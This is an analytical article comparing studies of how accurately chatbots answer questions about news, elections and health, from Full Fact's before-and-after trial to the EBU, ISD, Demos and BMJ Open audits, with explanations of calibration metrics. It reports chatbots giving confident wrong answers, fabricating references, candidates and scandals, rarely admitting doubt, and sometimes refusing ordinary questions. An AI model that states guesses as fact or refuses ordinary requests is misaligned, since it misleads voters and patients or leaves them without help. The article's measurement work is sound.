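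Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the most powerful AI models, but ministers have since preferred a flexible approach that they call pro-innovation. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that Andrew Dudfield, Full Fact's head of AI, said at the launch of ODI's research that UK regulation therefore rests on principles. There is a reasonable case for flexibility, because detailed rules quickly become outdated. It is already odd for the law to treat chatbots that search the web differently from those that don't, when many products switch between the two from one question to the next. Full Fact's proposals would avoid this problem by applying to widely used systems however they produce their answers.

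Full Fact says the prime minister, Andy Burnham, is among the leaders calling for new global standards and principles for AI regulation. In the UK, the Representation of the People Bill was the most likely way to introduce AI rules for elections, but at committee stage Parliament rejected amendments on regulating online services as out of scope. The bill is therefore unlikely to place any duty on chatbots, including when they explain its new rule allowing voters to use bank cards as ID.

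## What chatbots said before and after a fact check was published

Full Fact presents the benchmark partly as a response to its own earlier trial, which dealt more with fresh rumours than with settled rules. From February 2026, reporters who were about to publish a fact check wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim. They put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models before the article was published and again afterwards. Full Fact published the results on 28 August and counted 39 major errors in the first five months.

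That figure counts list entries, 33 from before publication and six from after. One entry often covers several models, and counting each model separately gives 60 wrong answers before publication and seven after.

| Model | Wrong answers listed before publication | Wrong answers listed after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 | 0 |
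| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |

Of the 33 earlier entries, 27 are about pictures or videos. Some were AI-generated, and others were real footage with a false caption, such as a Bengali-language Green Party campaign video that Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash described as an election win celebration. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how chatbots answer questions such as who needs voter ID, and it doesn't conflict with the October report, in which no chatbot repeated the core misinformation.

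### Three claims, before and after

On 10 July 2026 a window broke on a Ryanair flight from Greece to Germany. Passengers said one man's head and shoulder went through it, which Ryanair disputes. A fake picture of the damage then spread online. Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane after passenger was nearly sucked out* points out that it shows the whole window frame destroyed and glass across the seats, unlike the real photographs. The picture also contains an invisible watermark from OpenAI's image tools. Before the fact check was published, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's own ChatGPT all answered that the picture was real. All three answered correctly afterwards.

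The results were more mixed for a picture that supposedly showed Earth from the window of Artemis II, the NASA mission that flew four astronauts around the moon in April. Full Fact's *Fake image of Earth from Artemis II mission shared online* reports that the picture carries Google's AI watermark and shows a five-sided window, while the real capsule's have four sides. Before publication, Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted the picture as real. Afterward, Grok and one Gemini model answered correctly using Full Fact's work, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro repeated the mistake.

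By elimination, the Gemini model that answered correctly was 3.1 Pro. It is not listed among the models that first got the Artemis window picture wrong, although it had accepted a similar fake showing Earth behind a moon crater. Grok is therefore the only chatbot that clearly changed its answer about the window picture. Full Fact does not say what ChatGPT answered the second time.

In the third case, videos imitating the voice of a Sky News editor claimed that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had said the UK had "lost its moral compass", and that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had banned him from the country. Full Fact found no evidence for the quote and established that there was no ban. Before the fact check was published, Grok correctly said there was no ban but accepted the quote as real. Afterwards, it dropped the quote but wrongly said that Mamdani was not the mayor of New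 York. The fact check's opening line describes him as the mayor, so Grok either didn't use the article or used only part of it. Grok's second answer would still pass a test that checked only for the original error.

### Whether the fact checks caused the corrections

Some of the chatbots' second answers cited the new fact check, so the article very likely contributed to them. Answers without a citation could have other causes. Fact checkers elsewhere often examine the same rumour. In April, *AI image shared as photo of Earth taken from Artemis II*, from the Azerbaijani fact-checking site Faktyoxla, also used Google's watermark to debunk what seems to be the same picture. A chatbot that searched the web could have found either article, or news reports with the genuine photographs.

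Some of the apparent corrections may also be due to chance. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about a picture wrongly 40% of the time, regardless of what anyone publishes. If a reporter finds an error and asks again, the chatbot will be right 60% of the time, and the change will look like a correction. But random variation should also turn some right answers into wrong ones. Full Fact's list of later mistakes contains five entries where models repeated an error and only one new error, which Grok made about Mamdani on a question it had already partly got wrong. If reporters asked every model every question twice, this pattern suggests a real improvement between the two rounds. It doesn't show whether the improvement came from Full Fact's articles or from other material that appeared online in the meantime.

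A comparison group would help reporters tell whether publishing a fact check improved the chatbots' answers. They could ask about some claims twice, several days apart, before publishing anything, and see how often the answers improved anyway. They could also run each question through the API with web search off, so the model couldn't read the new article. If the answers improved only with search on, the cause would have to be something the search found.

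Full Fact also does not say how many questions it asked, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from its list. If reporters asked all five models about only the 33 claims on the list, the 60 wrong answers would be 36% of the total. If they asked about every claim Full Fact checked, which would be roughly 270 in five months at its 2025 pace, the figure would be about 4%.

Even a known error rate would apply only to claims like these, which Full Fact picks because they look misleading. A chatbot that called every viral picture fake would have done well in this trial but would be useless for checking real ones. The list includes one error of this kind, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro described genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, both before and after the fact check.

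One strength of the trial is that reporters put their questions to the chatbots while a rumour was already spreading but before their own correction existed. Many people would want to check the rumour at that point.

### The dispute over testing through the API

OpenAI told Full Fact that it took the examples seriously and that factual accuracy remained an important focus. It objected that Full Fact had used the API instead of the typical consumer version of ChatGPT. It also said that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the underlying image or video files, and that this mattered when interpreting the results.

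Google complained that the trial used "out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel" that did not represent how most people use AI. It said it had tested the same claims on the Gemini website after Full Fact got in touch, and that "they were consistently debunked". Full Fact also approached X about Grok but got no reply.

Full Fact sampled three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro) because it cannot tell which versions people use in apps or online. Google describes its Pro models as best for complex tasks, while Flash models are faster and cheaper. For ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4, Full Fact did not specify a particular model within the API.

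Google's point about the models' age is partly right. The two older models gave 21 of the 28 wrong Gemini answers before publication. But 3.1 Pro, which belonged to what Full Fact called Google's most recent generation, gave the other seven, plus two of the four wrong Gemini answers afterwards. Google's own retest doesn't show what the Gemini website would have answered before the fact checks were published, because it took place after Full Fact had got in touch about the errors. By then a chatbot with web search could probably find many of the fact checks, and Full Fact's second round had also produced corrections.

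OpenAI's point about links seems stronger, given how many of the claims were about pictures and videos. A model that receives a link may never receive the picture. Some answers look like guesses about a picture the model could not see. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan as "the back of a bus", and ChatGPT called it a car boot sale. An uploaded file might have produced better answers. But even if the prompt was poor, a chatbot that cannot open a link should say so. ChatGPT instead expressed unwarranted confidence, matching a video of a fire in Glasgow to a named street in Tel Aviv, an Israeli news outlet and an exact date in 2024.

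In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested whether the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps do better than the APIs. They sent identical prompts from nine benchmarks to seven consumer products and to the closest matching API models, within seconds of each other, and repeated each prompt five times. The API answers were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate. They were also more consistent. Two tries at the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time in the consumer products. Copying publicly circulated versions of the products' hidden instructions into the API brought its consistency close to theirs but left the accuracy gap almost unchanged.

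This evidence suggests that API testing would, if anything, make a chatbot look better than it is. However, Wang and colleagues turned off web search in ChatGPT and Claude and told Gemini not to use it, and search probably matters most for a day-old rumour. They also could not confirm that each product and its API ran exactly the same model.

The difference between the API and the consumer product can change direction from one model to the next. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT in which another model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, through the API as in the consumer product. With ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. When they retested one API model two months later, its behaviour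 had completely reversed. These conversations are very different from factual questions, but they are a good reason not to assume that results from the API and the consumer product will match, or that they will stay the same over time.

According to Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke's *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), auditors who test a stand-in for a chatbot need to know both the underlying model and the hidden instructions, or the results may not be meaningful for the real product. Full Fact knew neither for certain. Its uncertainty about versions justified sampling several models but not leaving out the apps, since users get whatever version an app runs. Reporters were already writing each question by hand and could have typed some into the apps too. The companies are right that the trial does not measure their consumer products, but they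 have not shown that those products would have done better before the fact checks came out.

### The same claims with and without a fact check

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared models' verdicts with and without fact-check summaries, which Full Fact's smaller trial did not do. They gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already rated. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or say they lacked enough information. Each model judged every claim first without, and then with, summaries of PolitiFact articles from the database described earlier. The claims and models stayed the same, so any large difference must come from the summaries.

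The researchers scored the results with macro F1, which is based on precision and recall. A label's precision is the share of a model's uses of that label that were right, and its recall is the share of the claims deserving the label that received it. A label's F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. The best system, GPT-4o with web search and summaries, was practically always right when it called a claim "Pants on Fire" (precision 1.00), but it caught only 64% of such claims (recall 0.64), so its F1 for that label was 0.78. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all six labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. This system's macro F1 was 0.92.

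| Macro F1 | Claim alone | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| o1, a reasoning model | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, a small model | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Across models and settings, the summaries raised macro F1 by an average of 233%. This is strong evidence that models can use a fact check they are given, but the test made that fairly easy. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the six summaries included the right one for 98% of claims, so a model mostly had to recognise the right summary and copy its verdict. The small Llama model often failed to do this.

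Web search is closer to what happens after Full Fact publishes an article, because the chatbot has to find the article itself. GPT-4o with search linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers and did far better than GPT-4o without search. Gemini 2.0 Flash with search included any link in only 14 answers and did slightly worse than without search. A published correction seems to help a great deal if the software retrieves it, which may be why some models in Full Fact's trial changed their answers while others did not. DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news, where there may be no fact check to retrieve.

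Their models date from mid-2024 to early 2025, so they are even older than the Gemini 2.5 models that Google called out of date. Later results look better, at least for known falsehoods. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. NPR published this two days after Full Fact's much more negative report. The results may differ partly because debunkings of established propaganda are already online, whereas Full Fact asked its first question before its own article existed.

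The newer paper *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, to score how misleading 2,159 PolitiFact claims were, then split the scores into two groups, true and false. The macro F1 was 0.73. This is not comparable with the six-label scores because two labels are much easier. Even calling every claim false would have scored 0.48. GPT-5.4 caught 91% of the false and mostly false claims, but also classed about a third of the true and mostly true ones as misleading. Full Fact's trial could hardly have detected that kind of error, since nearly everything it asked about was false.

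## What journalists and other experts found when they graded chatbot answers

Other groups have graded answers to larger sets of questions than Full Fact did, and their published failure rates range from about 5% to 90%. They tested many of the same chatbots between February 2025 and October 2026. The models changed a good deal in that time, but most of the variation comes from which questions each group chose and what it counted as a failure.

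### News questions graded by public broadcasters

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests together with the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Graders from the broadcasters marked 2,709 answers.

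The journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added a slant that the cited source lacked. They rated each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and at least a minor one in 81%. Significant issues were most common in sourcing (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%).

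Many of the factual errors were outdated information. In late May 2025 ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot made the same mistake in a reply that also gave the date of Francis's death. Copilot also told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing an article from 2006.

Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three chatbots. Without Gemini, the overall rate falls from 45% to about 34%. Significant accuracy issues were almost equally common across all four, at 18% to 22% of answers.

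The wording of the questions may also have added sourcing errors. Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users would include, and a chatbot that found nothing suitable might still name the broadcaster as its source. Public broadcasters also want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, so bad results help their case. But they published many of the faulty answers and explained what was wrong with each, so readers can judge for themselves.

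The EBU believes over-confidence makes the chatbots' other problems worse. The broadcasters complained that chatbots almost always answered, wrote in the tone of a polished news article, and rarely admitted doubt. One BBC journalist noted that Gemini would not simply say "we don't know". When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they hadn't been, and suggested the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Portugal's RTP got a very similar reply.

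The journalists did not score confidence, so these examples can't show whether the chatbots sounded less sure when they were wrong, which is what a user would need to know. The journalists also reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. Hardly any users will do that, so an answer's tone probably strongly affects whether people believe it.

### Election questions

The 90% figure comes from Forum AI, an American company. Its founder, Campbell Brown, is a former television journalist who later ran news partnerships at Meta, according to AI Directory. *Forum AI Scales Elite Experts for LLM Evaluation* describes the company as selling tests, expert ratings and training data for AI models. Forum AI therefore gains if developers decide they need outside help.

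Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* presents a benchmark of 3,136 prompts on politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health and everyday questions. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok gave 12,542 answers in total. Former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and other experts helped define what counted as a good answer. Forum AI then adjusted AI models until they agreed with the experts 86% of the time, and used those models to grade the answers.

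An answer failed if it contained a factual error, leaned clearly to one political side, or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. By that standard, 90% of answers about the US midterm elections failed. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that graders found a factual error in nearly 36% of election answers. The other 54%, or three in five of the failed answers, must have failed only for bias or sourcing.

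Some of those failures still matter. Forum AI prompted the chatbots with two opposite claims, that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it, and ChatGPT's answer changed to match whichever claim it was given. Full Fact would presumably count that against both consistency and civic responsibility. Other failures seem minor. When asked what form of government the United States has, Claude cited *Global Times*, a Chinese state tabloid. The source is odd, but the answer could well have been correct.

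Using AI graders made a test of this size possible, but about one in seven (14%) of their verdicts differed from the experts'. The graders were probably better at judging facts than bias or sources. They found factual errors in only 9% of ChatGPT's answers across all topics, and a figure that low would be very unlikely if they had wrongly failed 14% of its accurate answers.

The main British study is Demos' *Electoral Hallucinations* (2026). Demos tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and Replika (a companion chatbot) on a single day before the Scottish Parliament election in May. The figure of 34.1%, which Local Government Lawyer reported, is the share of answers with a factual error. Robinson, in *A Scottish Post*, gives more detail: the test took place on 27 March, with 75 questions to each service about three real constituencies. (The error rates for individual services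 fit 78 answers each, or 390 in all, so the true number may be slightly higher.)

About 25% of the answers were partly accurate and 9% were entirely inaccurate. Replika did worst, with errors in 56% of its answers, but it is a virtual companion, and probably few voters would ask it about their constituency. Without Replika, and assuming 78 answers per service, the overall error rate falls from 34% to about 29%.

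Some errors were serious. The services invented a candidate, an expenses scandal and an allegation of nepotism, and got the date of the election wrong. They also wrongly told Scottish voters that they needed ID, perhaps by applying the rules for English elections to Scotland.

The American audit with the most answers produced much lower error rates. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned it from Dewey Digital, part of the consultancy Dewey Square Group. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers asked about 63 close races, using questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

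The error rates for voting rules come from a sample from October, not the full 151,872 answers. In that sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote got a fact wrong or gave an outdated version of it, and 5.9% had problems serious enough to mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Across all the questions, including those on candidates and policies, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error, or 10.9% when misleading claims are included.

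On the voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot one in four, and ChatGPT one in ten. If each of the seven services contributed equally to the sample, the other four must have been wrong or outdated about 7% of the time on average. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, a mistake that could keep someone from voting.

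McQue (2026) covered the audit for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. NPR also ran its own test, in which four of five chatbots, when pushed, produced lists of candidates to vote for. Such a list might contain no factual errors, in which case an accuracy audit would not flag it.

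A smaller American audit is more useful for comparing definitions because it sorted faults by kind. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit that studies online disinformation and extremism, tested six models in June 2026. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes the 2,400 answers, which covered ten states in English and Spanish. Each state had 15 ordinary questions about voting and five leading questions based on false or disputed claims. Seven analysts, with help from a language model, graded the answers to the ordinary questions against reference answers that ISD had prepared from official sources.

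### Questions designed to cause mistakes

Some researchers choose questions likely to expose a weakness, a method known as adversarial testing. Researchers did this with health questions in February 2025 for a study in the medical journal BMJ Open, with funding from an AI research centre at Wake Forest University School of Medicine. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that they asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, all areas where misinformation is common.

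The researchers called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead somebody without medical training towards an ineffective treatment or harm. Half of the 250 answers were problematic, and roughly 50 (20%) were highly problematic. Open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of those 50. Prompts with a fixed set of possible answers led to much better answers, perhaps because chatbots add doubtful items when they have to fill a list.

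The answers nearly always sounded certain and carried few caveats. The chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions. Both refusals came from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. That is 0.8%, close to the 0.5% that the EBU recorded for news questions (17 refusals in 3,113). The health study had about 25 highly problematic answers for every refusal, so the chatbots clearly did not always decline when they lacked a good answer.

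NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the news. The EBU cites NewsGuard's finding that chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). The share that answered without repeating a false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%.

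Chatbots can also fail users by refusing to answer. Copilot told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that it could not discuss a case in which patients had accused a doctor of abuse, one of the country's biggest news stories that year. In the midterms audit, 32% of Spanish questions about voting ended in a refusal, a technical error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Someone who needs to know a registration deadline gets no help from these responses, but at least knows to look elsewhere.

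The test by NPR and NewsGuard in July 2026 was also adversarial, but the chatbots did well. Huo explains that the researchers took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). NewsGuard put all 30 questions to the six most-used chatbots in the US (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI), which had web access, and NPR graded the 180 replies.

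NPR counted a reply as a debunking only if it challenged the false story at the start, analysed it accurately in the body, and reached the right conclusion. About three quarters of replies did all three. The rest counted as failures, even if they did one or two. Meta AI, for instance, repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally and added a warning about its source only in the sixth paragraph. NPR checked the central claims but did not verify every sentence, so a stricter grader could have found more faults.

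In comparing chatbots with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot reply as a failure only if it did not challenge the false story at all. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. That rule is generous to search engines, since a user might click on a false article even when a good one appears beneath it. The chatbots still failed less often, but the comparison used only 15 stories, so the size of their lead could change a good deal with another set.

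### Why the failure rates differ

The table shows each study's headline failure rate beside a narrower rate from the same data. It omits the NPR and NewsGuard test because Huo's article gives only an approximate overall rate.

| Study | Answers behind the rate | Headline definition of failure | Rate | Narrower definition | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, elections | Part of 12,542 | Factual error, bias or poor source | 90% | Factual error | 36% |
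| BMJ Open, health | 250 | Could lead to ineffective treatment or harm | 50% | Highly problematic | 20% |
| EBU, news | 2,709 | Any significant issue | 45% | Significant accuracy issue | 20% |
| Demos, elections | About 390 | Any factual error | 34% | Entirely inaccurate | 9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, voting | 900 | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| Gardner, voting | October sample | Outdated or inaccurate | 14% | Could mislead a voter | 6% |

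Every rate falls by at least half under the narrower definition, and the ISD audit shows most clearly which flaws that definition excludes. In its headline figure, 29% of 900 English answers to ordinary questions (15 questions, ten states, six models), or about 260, had some flaw. About 108 answers (12%) were outdated or inaccurate, and about 54 (6%) remain when the outdated ones are excluded.

The narrowest figure may not be the fairest, because a registration deadline from the last election can stop somebody voting just as an invented one can. The 16% of answers that ISD classed as incomplete could also do harm, since its graders used that category when a voter who followed the answer might miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. The rate that matters to a voter is between 12% and 29%, depending on how many of those omissions would have caused trouble.

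Definitions that fail an answer for a single error also penalise long answers. Huo cites research at Washington University in St. Louis, which found that about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support from the cited sources. If unsupported claims occurred independently, an answer with one claim would contain an unsupported claim 11% of the time, and an answer with five claims would contain at least one 45% of the time. Each claim would be just as reliable in the longer answer, but a grader who failed whole answers would report a failure rate four times as high.

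Press coverage tends to use the wider or more extreme number. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes nearly a third of voting answers as incomplete or outdated, which matches the 29% in the ISD audit. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) covers a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides that found errors in basic information "at rates as high as 48 percent". That figure is the worst result, and the average may be far lower.

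Adversarial questions do not always raise the failure rate. In the ISD audit, chatbots handled leading questions better than other questions. No model affirmed a false or misleading claim in more than 4% of its English answers, although some gave vague answers more often. The BMJ Open researchers, however, acknowledged that their approach may have overstated how common bad answers are. A later study, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, asked four chatbots about a wrist injury and found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers (18%), none of them potentially harmful.

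This is probably because corrections of famous false claims, such as stories of rigged voting machines, are already online, as they were for the propaganda stories. Fewer pages explain a new deadline in one state, and many old pages still give the previous one. Huo also cites a working paper by the disinformation researcher Morgan Wack, which found that AI tools make more errors when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

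Accuracy also varies by product, but the studies disagree about which products are best. Demos found errors in 46% of ChatGPT's answers and 9% of Grok's, while Forum AI found factual errors in 9% of ChatGPT's and 43% of Grok's. In the ISD audit, 89% of ChatGPT's English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 66% of Grok's. Demos asked about Scottish constituencies and the other two asked mainly about American subjects, so one chatbot may have been better at finding local British information. None of these rankings seems safe to apply to a different set of questions.

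These studies give little evidence on whether free versions do worse than paid ones. The BBC used mostly paid versions when it first tested the same four assistants in December 2024, and free ones in the EBU study about six months later. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with a significant issue still fell from 51% to 37%, but several other things had changed, including the models and the questions, which were less likely to concern fast-moving stories the second time. The share with significant accuracy issues fell only from 31% to 25%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second.

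The studies' dates also explain part of the spread. In 2024, expert testers for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* rated about half of the election answers as inaccurate. One answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message, which no American state allows. Two years later, ISD's graders classed 12% of the answers to ordinary questions as outdated or inaccurate. The questions were different, so the drop is not a precise measure of progress, but it is large and fits other observations. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google AI before the 2026 midterms, found their answers to voters incomplete and inconsistent even as accuracy improved.

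Web search should help with recent facts, and most of the newer tests allowed it, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. All four assistants in the EBU study could search, yet three named the wrong pope. The BMJ Open researchers said that chatbots do not look up current information by default, which was more accurate in early 2025 than it is now. Health advice changes more slowly than election rules, so a lack of search probably explains less of their result than the difficulty of the questions does.

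### Where the results match Full Fact's

Full Fact's finding that chatbots present old facts as current has the strongest support. The same problem appears in the EBU's examples, the midterms audit, and the ISD audit, where 20% of DeepSeek's English answers relied on past election cycles. These studies used different questions in different countries, and their graders worked separately.

Missing context is another recurring problem. The EBU found significant problems with it in 14% of answers, and ISD's graders marked 16% as incomplete. The figures are close, but the two groups were looking for different kinds of omission. For example, a journalist might want an answer about tariffs to include another point of view, while a voter needs to know which documents to bring.

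Weak sourcing is just as common, but it is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's citation habits and its accuracy. ChatGPT and Gemini did similarly well even though they cited very different numbers and kinds of sources. In Forum AI's results, Claude had the best average score for source quality, yet 41% of its answers contained a factual error. This evidence supports Full Fact's decision to score transparency separately from factuality. A good link still lets a user check an answer if the page exists. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that between 18% and 50% of the references in ChatGPT's answers about the skin condition were fabricated.

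Sometimes a chatbot's source is itself false. In October 2026 the American firm Wedgewood Polls admitted making up most of its survey data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) found that chatbots' answers about 15 midterm races had included the firm's polling. *The New York Times* and other organisations that collect polls had also picked up the numbers, so a careful human researcher could have repeated them.

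The studies offer less evidence on day-to-day changes in chatbot answers, the inconsistency that gave Full Fact's report its title. ISD ran each prompt only once and warned that a second run might have produced a materially different answer. Robinson describes a BBC Wales test before the Senedd election in which chatbots gave different advice for identical voter profiles. ChatGPT pointed a floating voter towards Labour or Plaid Cymru, while Grok pointed the same voter towards Reform. That difference between chatbots doesn't show whether either one's answers change over time.

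Several results are evidence against calling chatbots unreliable in general. Full Fact, NPR and ISD all found that chatbots usually resist well-known falsehoods. Chatbots also do well on simple, stable facts. The EBU's journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. In the midterms audit, about 86% of answers on voting rules contained no outdated or inaccurate fact.

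A failure rate also means little without a comparison to what people would otherwise use, and only the NPR and NewsGuard test included one. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have advised voters to use an internet search instead of AI tools, but that the tools were becoming more accurate. He also said that few voters will spend hours researching their options at the county clerk's office.

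## How often models guess, and why they state guesses as facts

The EBU's journalists and the BMJ Open researchers noticed that chatbots rarely admitted doubt, but did not measure this. Researchers who do measure it either ask the model for the probability that each answer is correct or count the questions it declines to answer.

### Scoring stated confidence

Suppose a chatbot gives a probability with every answer. Researchers often summarise its calibration as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups, called bins, by stated confidence. They then take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps so that larger bins count for more:

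ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. If a chatbot gives 100 answers, all at 90% confidence, and 70 are right, there is only one bin, and the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, judges each answer separately. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

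Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − o_i)²

A lower score is better. In the same example, each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25. A chatbot that said "50%" every time would also score 0.25, however many answers it got right. If the overconfident chatbot had said "70%" each time, it would have scored 0.21.

Saying "70%" each time would also have reduced its ECE to zero. Another chatbot might be certain of 50 answers, all of them right, and 40% sure of the other 50, of which 20 are right. Its ECE is also zero, but its Brier score is 0.12, because it is more confident in the answers that are more likely to be right.

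Small samples also inflate the measured ECE. A perfectly calibrated chatbot that gives ten answers at 90% confidence will get exactly nine right only 39% of the time, and any other result counts as calibration error.

### What AA-Omniscience counts

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a simpler signal of confidence, which is whether a model answers at all. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An automated system writes the questions from authoritative sources and filters out those that are ambiguous or too easy. The models have no web search and are instructed to answer only if they are confident, because giving no answer is better than a wrong one.

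Another model then sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as:

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it did not get right. A hedged wrong answer such as "Probably 28.0" would presumably also count as incorrect, so the rate measures guessing but gives little information about tone.

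Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the newest guessing rates, from 17 November, as 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at the setting that allows the most reasoning. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%. Google's newest models guess far less. The leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model. At the time, Google had released Carbon only to selected users, so most people were probably using models that guessed more.

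A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of answers are false. An example with three hypothetical chatbots taking the same 100-question test shows why.

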